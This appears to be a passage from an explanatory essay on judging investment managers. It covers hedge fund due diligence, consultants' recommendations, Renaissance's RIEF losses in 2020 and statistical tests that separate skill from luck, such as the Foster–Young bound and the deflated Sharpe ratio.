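Investigated funds took in new money averaging about 1.5 times their earlier assets, compared with about 0.6 times for similar funds without a report. Funds with a history of legal or regulatory problems took in more, relative to their size, than funds without one (1.7 times against 1.3), though the paper does not test whether that gap could be due to chance. The investigated funds did not go on to outperform the similar funds by a statistically significant margin.

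### Did investors ignore the warnings?

Brown and colleagues conclude that institutions investing in hedge funds were "merely chasing past high returns", but other readings are possible.

Most investors may never have seen the warnings. Each report went to the client who paid for it, and other clients could buy access, but the study measures money from all investors. A client could have read a bad report and decided against the fund while other investors put money in. The authors reply that the largest investors in these funds held an average of 21% of the assets, so one client's decision could noticeably affect the total. They add that news of a bad report may spread, but neither point shows what the client did.

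Public filings from 2006 provide better evidence. Most American hedge funds briefly had to register with the SEC that year and disclose conflicts of interest and past legal trouble. In an earlier study, the same four researchers found that operational risk in those filings was also unrelated to flows. Many investors may not have read the filings, but anyone could, so the secrecy of the due diligence reports cannot be the whole explanation.

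Investors might instead have disregarded the warnings because of reassuring private knowledge. A fund of funds that has dealt with a manager for ten years, for example, may have good reason to overlook a disputed signature rule or an old lawsuit. If this knowledge had generally been sound, the high-scoring funds should have performed normally, but they did worse on average. Some investors may still have picked the better funds among them, but the study cannot identify those investors.

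High inflows after a report also partly reflect the interest that prompted it, since investors rarely spend $12,500 on a report about a fund they don't expect to buy. The data omit managers whom investors rejected after reading a questionnaire, before ordering a report. Clients also disproportionately ordered reports on funds without a major auditor, so the rates of misrepresentation don't apply to hedge funds as a whole.

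To correct for selection, Brown and colleagues estimated how likely each of about 9,000 funds was to receive a report, then added a term based on that estimate to their other models. The term was significant in the model of flows, which confirms that selection mattered, but the score still had no detectable effect. The correction is only as good as the estimate, which could not include a client's private reasons for ordering a report.

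The sample was also small. For each extra point on the score, a rough 95% range for the change in inflows runs from a fall worth 32% of a fund's assets to a rise worth 13%. Investors as a group may have held back a little from badly run funds, but they did not avoid them. The timing of the reports may help explain why. By the time a report arrived, the client had already seen the fund earn excellent returns and had nearly decided to invest, so any warning had to change their mind. Some operational reviewers in SBAI's survey complained of the same problem.

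### Pension sponsors that hire and fire managers

Researchers have found that investors also chase returns when choosing ordinary stock and bond managers. Goyal and Wahal (2008), in *The Selection and Termination of Investment Managers by Plan Sponsors*, examined 3,400 plan sponsors (organisations responsible for pension funds, endowments and similar pools of money) from 1994 to 2003. Sponsors hired managers who had beaten their benchmarks by a wide margin, but those managers did not keep beating them after being hired. Sponsors that replaced a manager would have done about as well by keeping the old one.

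LeCompte's *Hiring and Firing Investment Managers* summarises a 2006 draft with a slightly different sample. Managers hired for American shares had beaten their benchmarks by a total of 12.0% over the three years before hiring, but beat them by only 0.7% over the three years after. Managers of international shares were an exception and kept much of their advantage, which went from 15.5% to 9.8%. Large sponsors were another exception, earning a positive excess return on the managers they hired.

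Switching may even have cost sponsors money. Institutional Investor's *The Futility of the Chase* reports figures from the same research showing that fired managers beat their benchmarks by 3.3 percentage points over the next three years, while newly hired managers beat theirs by 1 point. The published paper found no clear difference between the two groups in its matched comparison, so the safer conclusion is that sponsors gained nothing. They still had to pay for the change, and Wahal told AZ Big Media in *Changing investment management firms costly* that selling one portfolio and buying another can cost up to 2% of the money moved.

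A more recent study, *Choosing Investment Managers* (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz, 2023), uses a better comparison. It covers 5,245 hiring decisions by 1,336 American sponsors between 2002 and 2017, and compares each hired manager with the others, usually about a hundred, who offered the same kind of product that year. The hired managers outperformed these alternatives by 3.71 percentage points over the three years before hiring, then trailed them by 0.93 points over the three years after. Public pension funds accounted for all of the shortfall, while the managers hired by other sponsors did about as well as the alternatives.

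Luck in the winners' earlier records is a simpler explanation for the decline than new money making them too large to trade well. Goyal and colleagues doubt that new money had this effect, because the typical mandate was only 0.1% of the manager's existing assets.

They also tested whether personal connections give sponsors useful private knowledge. Using a commercial database of professional relationships, they found that a connection between a manager and a sponsor made hiring about 18% more likely. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of past performance made it about 29% more likely. Sponsors chose no better among managers they knew than among strangers, which suggests that the connections did not give them useful information. Connected managers did not charge lower fees either, though trustees may have found them easier to vet or defend to a board. Connections could be worth more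 with hedge funds, which are harder to judge from public information, but sponsors' confidence in managers they know is weak evidence that they know something valuable about them.

### The consultants who advise them

Many sponsors rely on investment consultants to shortlist managers. *Picking winners* (Jenkinson, Jones and Martinez, 2013), a draft of an article published in 2016, used annual surveys of consultants with about 90% of the world market. Between 1999 and 2011, an average of 29 firms a year named the managers of American shares they recommended to clients.

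The consultants' recommendations were tied more closely to their ratings of a manager's investment process than to past returns. A product that moved from the bottom of the performance rankings to the top gained about half an extra recommendation a year. A manager who made the same move in the process ratings (clear decisions, capable portfolio managers, a consistent philosophy) gained about six. Better client service, including more useful reports, added 1.2. The consultants who made the recommendations also gave the process ratings, so some of the link may come from high marks for managers they already liked.

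Sponsors followed the advice. When a third of consultants added a product to their lists, it took in about $0.8 billion within a year, or 10% of its size. But the recommended products returned about 1% a year less than the others when each product counted equally, and there was no significant difference when products were weighted by size. Jenkinson and colleagues attribute the shortfall to consultants favouring large products, which did worse. Even after allowing for this, they found no sign that the recommendations helped. CFA Institute's *Picking Winners* (2017), a digest of the final article, gives the same main results.

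Consultants followed the usual advice to look beyond the track record, but their views of managers' investment processes did not identify better managers. The hedge fund investigators had easier questions, such as whether moving cash requires two signatures, which an administrator can confirm. Nobody outside a firm can settle whether its investment philosophy is sound. The studies cover different kinds of fund and do not compare the methods directly, but the check that predicted trouble relied on facts outsiders could confirm.

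Some evidence favors consultants. In another draft of their study, Goyal and Wahal linked the use of a consultant to three-year returns 3.7% higher after hiring, according to AZ Big Media. However, they were comparing sponsors who used consultants with sponsors who didn't, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Jenkinson and colleagues compare the products consultants recommended with those they didn't, which tests more directly whether consultants can pick managers.

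Jenkinson and colleagues suggest that sponsors may keep using consultants because trustees value the reassurance, because a consultant's recommendation protects trustees from blame if a manager disappoints, or because trustees misjudge how good the advice is. Trustees had little chance to judge the advice properly because consultants did not publish their past recommendations.

Britain's financial regulator later obtained those records for 2006 to 2015 from three large consultants. *Virtual Reality* (Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared them with the consultants' marketing. The consultants claimed that their recommended products had earned an average of 1.73% a year above benchmark. The products had earned 0.20% a year less, before fees, than similar products that sponsors could have bought instead.

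The consultants' choice of benchmarks and data could produce the gap without any invented numbers. They compared their recommended products with market indices, which the average institutional product also beat before fees. Some included simulated returns, or returns that managers had added to a database after the fact. Some counted only products that had stayed on the recommended list for a minimum period, which excluded early failures. Some left out whole categories of product without a clear reason. One consultant claimed that 88% of its recommended products had beaten their benchmarks over five years. When Cookson and colleagues compared the three consultants' recommendations with the median product of the same type, about 52% beat it. Products that the consultants had told clients to withdraw money from beat their benchmarks by as much as the recommended products did.

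## Renaissance: a famous record and the funds sold to outsiders

Renaissance Technologies is a quantitative investment manager founded in 1982 by Jim Simons, a mathematician and former codebreaker for the US National Security Agency. Its Medallion fund has one of the best records in investing, earned with real money over more than three decades. But the firm had closed Medallion to outsiders by 2005 and has since sold them other funds. Clients of those funds had to decide how far Medallion's record applied to a different system from the same firm.

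### How Medallion earned its record

Medallion opened in 1988 as a trend-following commodities fund, betting that recent price moves would continue. It was losing money after six months, according to Bloomberg's *Renaissance Clients Pull Out After Firm’s Rotten Run of Results*, and Renaissance rebuilt it. After a few years of trial and error, Simons and his colleagues found that trades lasting from a few seconds to a few months worked best. Bloomberg compares this to weather forecasting, where rain in the next hour is easier to predict than a storm two weeks away. Institutional Investor reported that the fund earned 66% a year before fees and 39% after them from 1988 to 2021.

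Trades held only briefly also have a statistical advantage, because a fund can make more of them in a year. Suppose a model has the same small edge on every trade, and the trades succeed or fail independently. The expected profit grows in proportion to the number of trades, but the scatter around it grows only with the square root of that number. A fund that makes 100 times as many trades therefore has ten times the ratio of expected profit to scatter. Real trades are not fully independent and cost money, so the gain is smaller in practice, but a fast trader can still turn a small edge into a fairly steady annual profit.

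A fast trader can manage only so much money before its own orders move prices against it. Renaissance paid out Medallion's profits every year to hold the fund at around $10 billion, and it gradually removed the outside clients. Once the fund reached its limit, each outside dollar displaced an insider's dollar, so the firm's owners had good reason to keep the fund for themselves.

### The fund for outsiders

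In 2005 Renaissance launched the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund (RIEF), which could hold far more money because it traded far more slowly. The fees and borrowing in this comparison come from Renaissance Technologies' *Form ADV* (2020), the brochure it files with the SEC.

| | Medallion | RIEF |
|---|---|---|
| Open to | Insiders only, since 2005 | Outside institutions and some employees |
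| Trades | Shares, bonds, commodities and currencies | Mostly shares, with more bets on rises than falls |
| Holding period | Seconds to a few months | Up to a year |
| Borrowing | High and variable | About 2.5 to 1 on average |
| Size in early 2020 | About $10 billion | Nearly $36 billion |
| Highest fees | 5% of assets and 44% of profits | 1.5% of assets and 10% of profits |

Renaissance did not claim that RIEF would match Medallion. RIEF's first goal was to beat the S&P 500 by four to six percentage points a year. Renaissance later changed the goal to a higher risk-adjusted return than the index "over the long term", before fees. It also told investors that prices may be harder to predict over long periods than over short ones. So RIEF could take in $36 billion only by giving up the fast trading that had produced Medallion's returns. Clients had heard the warnings, but Bloomberg reports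 that they still hoped for some of Medallion's success.

One of Medallion's own investors told Institutional Investor that Medallion and the fund sold to outsiders shared only their software and senior managers, and that he saw no reason for their returns to be correlated. Medallion's record was good evidence that Renaissance hired able researchers and could find patterns in prices, but much weaker evidence that those researchers could predict prices a year ahead.

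Clients had already seen the two funds diverge. RIEF fell by 35.73% between May 2007 and April 2009. In 2008 it lost 16% while Medallion gained 82.4%. Institutional Investor's *Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund rises 41% in 2009, RIEF falls* (2010) reported RIEF's third annual loss in a row. RIEF then won many clients back with double-digit gains in most years of the following decade.

RIEF's investors also had the outside checks that Madoff's clients lacked. Bank of New York Mellon was the fund's administrator, independent custodians held its assets and a registered accounting firm audited it every year. Investors received weekly results and monthly commentaries. Renaissance generally did not disclose positions, although investors who met a higher minimum and accepted stricter confidentiality could see them quarterly, after a delay. An allocator could be confident that the money existed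 and that the reported returns were real, but none of these checks tested whether the forecasts were accurate.

### The losses of 2020

In 2020 Medallion gained 76%, while Renaissance's three funds for outsiders lost money: RIEF lost 19%, Institutional Diversified Alpha lost 32%, and Institutional Diversified Global Equities lost 31%.

Renaissance blamed its hedging. RIEF was supposed to have a beta of 0.4 or less, meaning that if the S&P 500 moved by 10%, the fund should move by about 4% or less in the same direction. A "beta model" estimated how sensitive the fund's shares were to the market, and the trading system used that estimate to decide how much market exposure to hedge. Renaissance disclosed in its brochure of 30 March 2020 that its beta models "have not performed as expected" in the recent turmoil, and told clients in April that it was looking for ways to improve them. In September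 it explained that the funds had hedged too little in the March crash and then too much in the rebound from April to June, because the models had "overcompensated".

A client could partly test this explanation with published figures. In the first quarter the index lost almost 20%, so a fund with a beta of 0.4 should have lost about 8%, but RIEF lost 14%. From April to December the index gained 47%, so the same fund should have gained about 19%, but RIEF must have lost about 6% to end the year down 19%. RIEF therefore fell short by about 25 percentage points in the rebound, compared with six in the crash.

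Hedging errors alone could explain these results if RIEF's actual beta was about 0.7 in the crash and slightly below zero afterwards. But bad share selection could also explain them, even if the fund kept its beta at exactly 0.4. A hedging fault lies in one component, which Renaissance might repair, while bad share selection would mean that its forecasts of share prices had stopped working. Weekly returns could help a client tell which had happened, though not very well if the fund's beta was changing from week to week.

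The Medallion investor said that nothing was wrong with the models and that "the world is wrong". In his view, no quantitative strategy could adapt to the way the pandemic and the stimulus payments had moved share prices. But Medallion is also a quantitative strategy, and it did adapt after "huge" swings in March, so his argument applies only to slow strategies. It offered RIEF's clients little reassurance, since they could not know when market conditions would suit the models again.

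By December, Renaissance was putting more weight on chance as an explanation. In a letter, it admitted that performance had been "terrible", and worse than its earlier record would have suggested for 2020. But it added that, according to its model, a record as long as the fund's would include stretches "every bit as bad", and that these were "not shocking". On a later call, executives told clients that the poor performance was a matter of odds and that the funds had recovered before. People who heard the call complained to Bloomberg that nobody apologised, adequately explained why the models had failed or described how the firm would fix them.

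Hedging errors and bad luck may both have contributed to the year's results, but they call for different responses. If the beta model was faulty, clients needed to know whether the repair had worked, but if the year was merely unlucky, they should have waited.

### How long a record has to be

How many years of results would a client need to separate skill from luck? The answer depends on a ratio like the Sharpe ratio: the average amount by which the fund beats an alternative each year, divided by the volatility of that amount. If the average margin is *m*, its volatility is *s* and the record covers *n* years, then the uncertainty in the average (its standard error) is *s*/√*n*. By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant when the average is at least 1.96 times its standard error. Solving for *n* gives:

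years needed = (1.96 ÷ ratio)²

A fund whose true ratio is exactly as assumed has only about an even chance of passing the test after that many years, because its results may fall above or below its true average. The formula for an 80% chance uses 2.8 instead of 1.96.

| Ratio | Years for an even chance of passing | Years for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 31 |
| 0.25 | 61 | 126 |

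Medallion's record is easily long enough. Even if the volatility of its 39% annual returns had also been 39%, about four years would have been enough, and it has had more than thirty. Few ordinary funds come close. The formula also assumes that the strategy stays the same, one year's result doesn't affect the next, and the record doesn't hide rare, very large losses.

Bloomberg reported that by the end of 2020 RIEF had earned 9.1% a year since its launch, compared with 9.7% for the S&P 500 with dividends. Institutional Investor gave a lower figure for the fund, 8.05%, from a database that ran to 25 December. Suppose the gap between the fund and the index had a volatility of 15 percentage points a year, which is plausible for a fund designed to move less than half as much as the market. Over about 15 years, the standard error is then 3.8 points. With Bloomberg's returns, the 95% range for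 RIEF's true margin runs from about 8 points a year below the index to 7 above it. That range includes both the original goal of four to six points above the index and a serious failure. If the true gap were the observed 0.6 points, it would take about 2,400 years of returns to distinguish it from zero.

RIEF had beaten the index in nine of its 16 calendar years, but a fair coin tossed 16 times has about a 40% chance of landing heads at least nine times. At the end of 2019, after more than 14 years, the fund was ahead of the index, with returns of roughly 11.4% a year against 9.1%. A bad 2020 put it behind.

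The change of goal also matters because a fund that takes less than half of the market's risk shouldn't have to match the market's return. If Treasury bills paid about 1% a year over the period, an investor with 40% in the index and 60% in bills would have had a beta of 0.4 and earned about 4.5% a year. RIEF earned 9.1%, which is 4.6 points more. But if its beta had averaged 0.8, the equivalent mix would have earned about 8%, and the margin would shrink to 1.1 points. Judging the fund therefore depends on its actual beta, which Renaissance had trouble estimating in 2020.

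Even the more flattering comparison is inconclusive. If the margin of 4.6 points had a volatility of 10 points a year, the ratio would be 0.46, and the fund would need about 18 years of returns to reach the threshold, but it had just over 15.

### Testing the firm's defence

Renaissance's argument from chance is sound but limited. Suppose a working model has a year as bad as 2020 once every 20 years on average. Its chance of avoiding such a year for 16 years is 0.95^16, or 44%, which leaves a 56% chance of at least one. Clients should therefore not be shocked by one.

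The result depends heavily on how rare the year was. If a working model has a year that bad only once in a hundred, the chance of seeing one in 16 years drops to 15%. Renaissance based its reassurance on its own model, which clients could not inspect. They could see that three of its funds had failed together, but not whether the three models had gone wrong separately or shared one fault. The brochure gave the same warning about beta models for all three funds, which suggests a shared fault.

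Clients needed to know how likely the model was to be broken, given that the bad year had happened, and the 56% figure doesn't measure that either. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 funds like RIEF have models that no longer work, and that a broken model has a terrible year half the time, while a working one has it one time in 20. Then 50 of the broken funds and 45 of the 900 working funds will have a terrible year. A client whose fund has just had one would put the chance that its model is broken at 50 in 95, or about 53%.

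A more trusting client might assume that only 20 of the 1,000 models are broken. By the same arithmetic, ten broken models and 49 working ones have the terrible year, so the chance of a broken model is only 17%. Both clients reason correctly from the same results, but they reach different answers because they trusted the firm to different degrees beforehand. For many of RIEF's clients, some of that trust presumably came from Medallion.

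An explanation that clients could check would have helped them more than further years of returns. If Renaissance had shown them its beta estimates for each week alongside the fund's actual sensitivity to the market, they could have seen how much of the loss came from hedging. Troy Gayeski of SkyBridge Capital, which invests in hedge funds, said such funds are so complex that their clients struggle to tell what caused a gain or a loss.

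### Leaving without an explanation

Clients could still withdraw their money. They took a net $1.85 billion out of the three funds in December 2020, asked for another $1.9 billion in January and were due to take out $1.65 billion in February. By June 2021, withdrawals paid or requested had reached $11.2 billion, according to The Wealth Advisor's *Renaissance Suffers $11 Billion Exodus With Meager Quant Returns*. That was more than a quarter of the money in Renaissance's hedge funds that were open to outside investors. Some employees also withdrew money in the early months. They may have known more about the models than outside clients did, or they may have had better uses for the money.

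A client can decide to redeem without finding out what went wrong. Suppose a broken model would trail the client's next best investment by ten percentage points a year, while a working one would beat it by three. The client should then redeem if the chance that the model is broken exceeds 3 in 13, or 23%. The client who puts that chance at 53% should leave, and the one who puts it at 17% should stay. Redemption is valuable to investors in an opaque strategy because it limits their losses if they misjudge a model they cannot inspect.

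Withdrawing money does not recover past losses, and clients who leave miss any later recovery. RIEF fell by another 9.5% in January 2021, so $100 invested at the start of 2020 had shrunk to about $73. According to YCharts, one class of the fund gained 20.09% in 2021 as a whole, which implies that a client who left at the end of January missed a gain of about a third over the next eleven months. Withdrawals peaked in April, after the fund had started to improve.

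The fund gained 4.91% in 2022, 7.08% in 2023, 22.29% in 2024 and 3.25% in 2025. A client who held that class from the start of 2020 to the end of 2025 turned $100 into about $136, a return of roughly 5% a year. The recovery suggests that the model was not permanently broken in 2020, but does not show whether it had always worked or Renaissance had since repaired it.

RIEF remained volatile in 2025. Hedgeweek reported that the fund was down about 8% for the month at one point in April, when new American tariffs upset markets. *Renaissance’s Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November* (Taub, 2025) reports that it lost 14.39% in October and then gained 12.65% in November. Investors who took the October loss as proof that the model was broken and left at the end of that month missed the November gain.

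In 2026 the same thing happened more slowly. The fund was down about 5% for the year in the spring, but by the end of October it was up 12.3%, including a 6% gain in October, when many other hedge funds lost money. Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses* reports that Diversified Alpha was up 22.4%. Renaissance had merged the Global Equities fund into Diversified Alpha at the end of 2023. RIEF had about $15 billion by May 2026, less than half of what it managed at the start of 2020.

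Clients had little power to demand better answers by threatening to leave. Even at RIEF's highest fee rate, withdrawals of $11.2 billion would cost Renaissance about $170 million a year in management fees. Medallion, a fund of around $10 billion, made its investors roughly $7.6 billion in 2020 alone. A firm that depended on outside money would have had more reason to explain itself.

The right to redeem also had limits. Renaissance could suspend or delay withdrawals in extraordinary circumstances, including when withdrawals were large enough to harm the investors who stayed. It could also hold back part of a departing client's money as a reserve, which would remain exposed to the fund's trading. RIEF held some positions too large to sell quickly without moving their prices, so a rush of withdrawals could have cost the remaining investors money. The right to redeem was therefore least dependable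 when many clients lost confidence at once, which was likely after a loss that nobody outside the firm could explain.

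## How a strategy without skill can show an excellent record

RIEF's clients had to judge a record that contained some terrible years. A record with almost no bad months can be even harder to judge, because a manager can produce one without any skill. The manager can take a risk that rarely causes a loss, or test many strategies on past prices and show investors only the best.

### Capital Decimation Partners

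Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, invented a hedge fund with a hidden risk, called Capital Decimation Partners. He simulated its results using actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999. *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001) presents these results before revealing the fund's strategy.

| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
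| Monthly volatility | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Losing months, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Total return | 2,721.3% | 367.1% |

The fund only sold put options on the S&P 500. Selling a put in effect insures the buyer against the index falling below the strike price. The fund's puts had strikes about 7% below the index and at most three months to expiry. Usually the index stayed above the strike, and the fund kept what the buyers had paid.

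The fund's first trade shows how large the risk was. In December 1991 the S&P 500 stood at 387, and the fund had $10 million. It sold 2,300 puts with a strike of 360 for about $1.06 million. The fund would keep all of that money if the index ended above 360 in March, but would owe $230,000 for every point the index ended below 360. If the index fell 19%, to 312, the fund would owe $11.04 million, almost everything it had, including the money from the puts. The index had fallen by about a fifth in a single day in October 1987.

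Nothing like that happened during the eight years of the simulation. The fund lost 18.3% in August 1998 and 16.2% in September, when Russia's default upset markets, but then gained 27.0% and 22.8% in the next two months. It finished the year up 87.3%. An investor might well have concluded the fund had proved itself in a crisis. Volatility and the Sharpe ratio are calculated only from past returns, so neither accounts for a crash the fund has so far escaped.

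Value at risk, a common figure in risk reports, has a similar weakness. It estimates the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as 5% of the time, and analysts often calculate it from past returns. Lo works out that if a rare event happens in one year out of 20, they would need 475 years of data to estimate its probability with a standard error of one percentage point.

Spreading money across several such funds may not help. In one of Lo's examples, two funds have nothing in common except a catastrophe that strikes in one period out of 1,000. The correlation between their returns is below 0.01 overall but about 0.9 during the catastrophe, so an allocator who bought both funds to diversify would lose that protection when the catastrophe struck.

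Selling insurance is a legitimate business, and Lo points out that reinsurers take similar risks knowingly and hold capital against them. Investors in a fund like his would have paid for skill when their returns were actually insurance premiums, and they would have set nothing aside to cover the claims.

### The 1/m bound

*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) works out how likely a manager without skill is to do this without being caught, for any level of outperformance.

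Take the fund's value and divide it by what the same money would have earned in the benchmark. This relative wealth starts at 1. If the manager has no skill and makes only fair bets, its expected value stays at 1, and it can never fall below zero. Let *p* be the probability that relative wealth ends at *m* or more. Those outcomes contribute at least *p* × *m* to the expected value, and the other outcomes cannot contribute less than zero. Therefore:

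*p* × *m* ≤ 1, so *p* ≤ 1/*m*

A manager can reach this limit by selling options. Suppose a fund has $100, and its manager wants to beat the benchmark by 10% this year. He picks an event with a 1 in 11 chance of happening, such as an unusually large rise in the index, and sells 110 options that each pay $1 if it happens. At a fair price of one eleventh of a dollar each, they bring in $10. With probability 10/11 the event does not happen and the fund has $110. Otherwise it pays out the whole $110 and has nothing left. (The example leaves out the benchmark's own return, which does not affect the odds.)

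Five successful years in a row multiply relative wealth by 1.1⁵, or 1.61. The chance of this is (10/11)⁵, which equals 1/1.61, or 62%. For other targets and periods, Foster and Young give the chance that a fund avoids a crash.

| Faked outperformance per year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
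| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

More frequent reports do not help, because the manager can split each year's bet into 365 daily bets with the same overall chance of survival.

The scheme also pays the manager well. Foster and Young imagine a manager called Oz who runs a version of it with $100 million and charges 2% of assets and 20% of profits above the return on Treasury bills. Oz can expect more than $19 million in fees over five years, and he has a 59% chance of getting through those years without a crash.

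They doubt that real managers use anything so crude, but they cite research showing that many equity hedge funds had returns resembling those from selling puts. This does not show that the managers meant to deceive anyone. A manager who honestly mistakes insurance premiums for the rewards of skill exposes clients to the same loss.

The share of good records that are fake depends on both a faker's 62% chance of surviving and how many managers are fakers. Suppose half of all new managers are fakers aiming for 10% a year, and the other half are skilled enough to beat the benchmark by 10% every year. After five years, fakers would make up 38% of the managers still in business.

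The bound also gives investors a test that works for any strategy. A fund that makes only fair bets has at most a 5% chance of multiplying its relative wealth by 20, so a 20-fold gain is significant at the usual 5% level. Foster, Stine and Young (2011) propose such a test in *A Markov Test for Alpha*. A fund that beats its benchmark by 10% a year needs 31 years to pass the test, and one that beats it by 4% a year needs 76. The formula applied to Renaissance's record is much less demanding, but it assumes that there are no rare, very large losses still to come.

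To show the danger of that assumption, they simulated a fund that holds the S&P 500 and adds 2% every six months with a bet that bankrupts it about one time in 50. The fund's average outperformance was 17 times its standard error, far above the usual threshold of about 2 for statistical significance. But their own test gave a p-value of 0.14, so luck remained a reasonable explanation.

### Clawbacks and personal stakes

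Investors might try to deter fakers with a clawback, which lets them recover fees they have already paid, but the worst it can do is leave the manager with nothing. It therefore works much like a contract that pays only at the end, which Foster and Young show is still attractive to a faker. Suppose a $100 million fund pays its manager 20% of whatever it has earned above the benchmark after ten years, and the benchmark doubles in that time. A manager who fakes returns of 3% a year above the benchmark has a 74% chance of collecting $13.8 million and otherwise collects nothing.

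Making managers invest their own money does not remove the incentive either. Fair bets leave the expected value of the manager's stake unchanged, and the manager still collects fees from clients. A manager may also be able to offset the stake with private trades. However, a manager who fears loss and has most of their savings in the fund may refuse a 38% chance of losing them, so a large stake that the manager cannot hedge is still worth asking for.

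Managers have a strong incentive to show good results, because good results attract new clients and more fees. Lim, Sensoy and Weisbach (2016) estimate in *Indirect Incentives of Hedge Fund Managers* that, for the average hedge fund, this incentive is at least 1.4 times as large as the combined incentive from performance fees and the manager's own stake.

Penalties seem more promising, since they can exceed what investors paid the manager. Suppose a manager must put $10 million in escrow for five years and loses it if the fund crashes. For simplicity, all amounts are measured relative to the benchmark, which is what the escrowed money earns.

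A skilled manager who can beat the benchmark by 10% a year could have turned that $10 million into $16.1 million by investing it herself, so she will accept the contract only if it pays more than $6.1 million in fees. A faker has a 62% chance of earning the fee and a 38% chance of losing $10 million. His expected profit is positive if the fee is above $6.1 million, the same threshold as the skilled manager's. Foster and Young prove that the two thresholds always match, so any penalty that keeps out fakers who care only about expected profit keeps out the skilled managers too.

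*Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), the journal version of their work, concludes that no pay scheme based on past returns alone can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. Postponed bonuses and clawbacks will therefore fail unless investors can also see managers' positions and strategies.

*Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, managers who want to look skilled secretly sell disaster insurance and add random variation to disguise it. "Fallen stars", whose early promise has given way to disappointing returns, are especially tempted. One common arrangement pays performance fees only when the fund rises above its previous peak. Makarov and Plantin find that this does not generally prevent the gambling when clients move their money in response to results. They design a contract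 that prevents it by postponing the manager's pay to dates that depend on cumulative performance. The delay works because gambling can fool investors only for a while, and in the long run they judge the manager's skill accurately.

The two results are compatible because Makarov and Plantin study how to stop a manager from gambling, while Foster and Young ask whether a contract can keep unskilled managers out. But an investor who relies on time to expose a manager without skill may have to wait decades, since a manager who fakes 3% a year has a better than even chance of lasting 20 years.

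### The best of many backtests

A good record can also mislead when nobody has hidden a risk, because someone chose it for being good. Foster and colleagues applied a refined version of their test to Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, from 1976 to 2010. The test gave a p-value of 0.00095, which would be impressive for a share picked at random. But people study Berkshire because it did well. If it was the best of 500 shares, correcting for that selection means multiplying the p-value by 500, which gives 0.475, far from significant.

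Selection is a bigger problem for backtests, because computers can easily run thousands of them. One popular rule buys a share when its average price over the past few days rises above its average over a longer period. Each choice of the two periods creates a new variant, and a researcher can test them all and keep the one that performed best.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2013), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculate how good the winner will look if none of the variants has any skill. Over *y* years, the measured Sharpe ratio of a strategy with no skill varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√*y*. If the researcher tries *N* independent variants, the best one will on average show a Sharpe ratio of about:

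(1/√*y*) × [(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(*N*e))]

Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For 100 variants, the part in square brackets is 2.53. Over five years, 1/√*y* is 0.447, so the best variant's expected Sharpe ratio is 1.13. With only 45 variants, it is still 1.0, slightly higher than the 0.95 that Cliffwater praised in Partner Fund Management's real record.

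Researchers often try to guard against this by holding back some of the data and testing the chosen strategy on it. The safeguard fails if they test another variant on the same data each time one disappoints. Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk for avoiding this problem. They presented a strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results six months later, so they could not have tuned it to the prices it would be tested on.

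### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned this reasoning into a correction that an investor can apply to a single backtest. It compares the measured Sharpe ratio, *SR*, with *SR*₀, the ratio that the best of the variants would be expected to show by luck:

Deflated Sharpe ratio = Z[(*SR* − *SR*₀) × √(*T* − 1) ÷ √(1 − skewness × *SR* + (kurtosis − 1) × *SR*²/4)]

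*T* is the number of returns in the backtest, and both Sharpe ratios are for a single period, such as a month. Skewness is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and kurtosis rises with the frequency of extreme returns. Both affect how far the measured ratio could be from the true one. Z converts the result into a probability.

Suppose a manager shows an investor five years of monthly backtested returns with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5. Suppose also that the returns follow a bell curve, and that the results of the strategy variants the manager tried differ only by chance.

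| Variants tried | Best Sharpe ratio expected from luck | Deflated Sharpe ratio of the backtest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 95% |
| 100 | 1.13 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 54% |

The backtest is the same in every row, but it is convincing if the manager tried one strategy and close to worthless if he tried 1,000. The percentage measures how clearly the result beats what luck alone would produce. It is not the probability that the strategy works, which also depends on how plausible the idea was before the test.

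An investor can calculate the length, skewness and kurtosis of a track record from its returns. Only the manager can know how many variants the firm tried and how widely their Sharpe ratios varied, and Bailey and colleagues say that analysts rarely report the number of variants. Some managers may not know that number either, if former employees discarded ideas without recording them. Counting is also hard because near-identical variants are not independent, so 1,000 small changes to one rule may amount to only a few dozen separate attempts.

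An investor who cannot find out how many variants of a strategy were tried can instead estimate how many would make the result unremarkable. For a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years, it takes about 1,400 independent variants. An automated search can easily test that many, though doing so by hand would have been a lot of work.

The correction does little about hidden losses because it estimates skewness from the returns in the sample. A fund that sells disaster insurance and has not yet had a disaster can appear to have no unusual risk.

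### What happened to 888 algorithms

Quantopian was a website where anyone could write trading algorithms and test them on past prices, which is called backtesting. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) used 888 of these algorithms to check whether good backtests led to good results, comparing each one's backtest with its performance on at least six months of later data.

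The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. Volatility, the largest past loss and whether the algorithm hedged its positions were more useful predictors. A machine-learning model that combined many features of each backtest explained 17% of the variation in later performance among algorithms it was not trained on. A portfolio chosen with this model also did better than one made up of the algorithms with the highest backtested Sharpe ratios.

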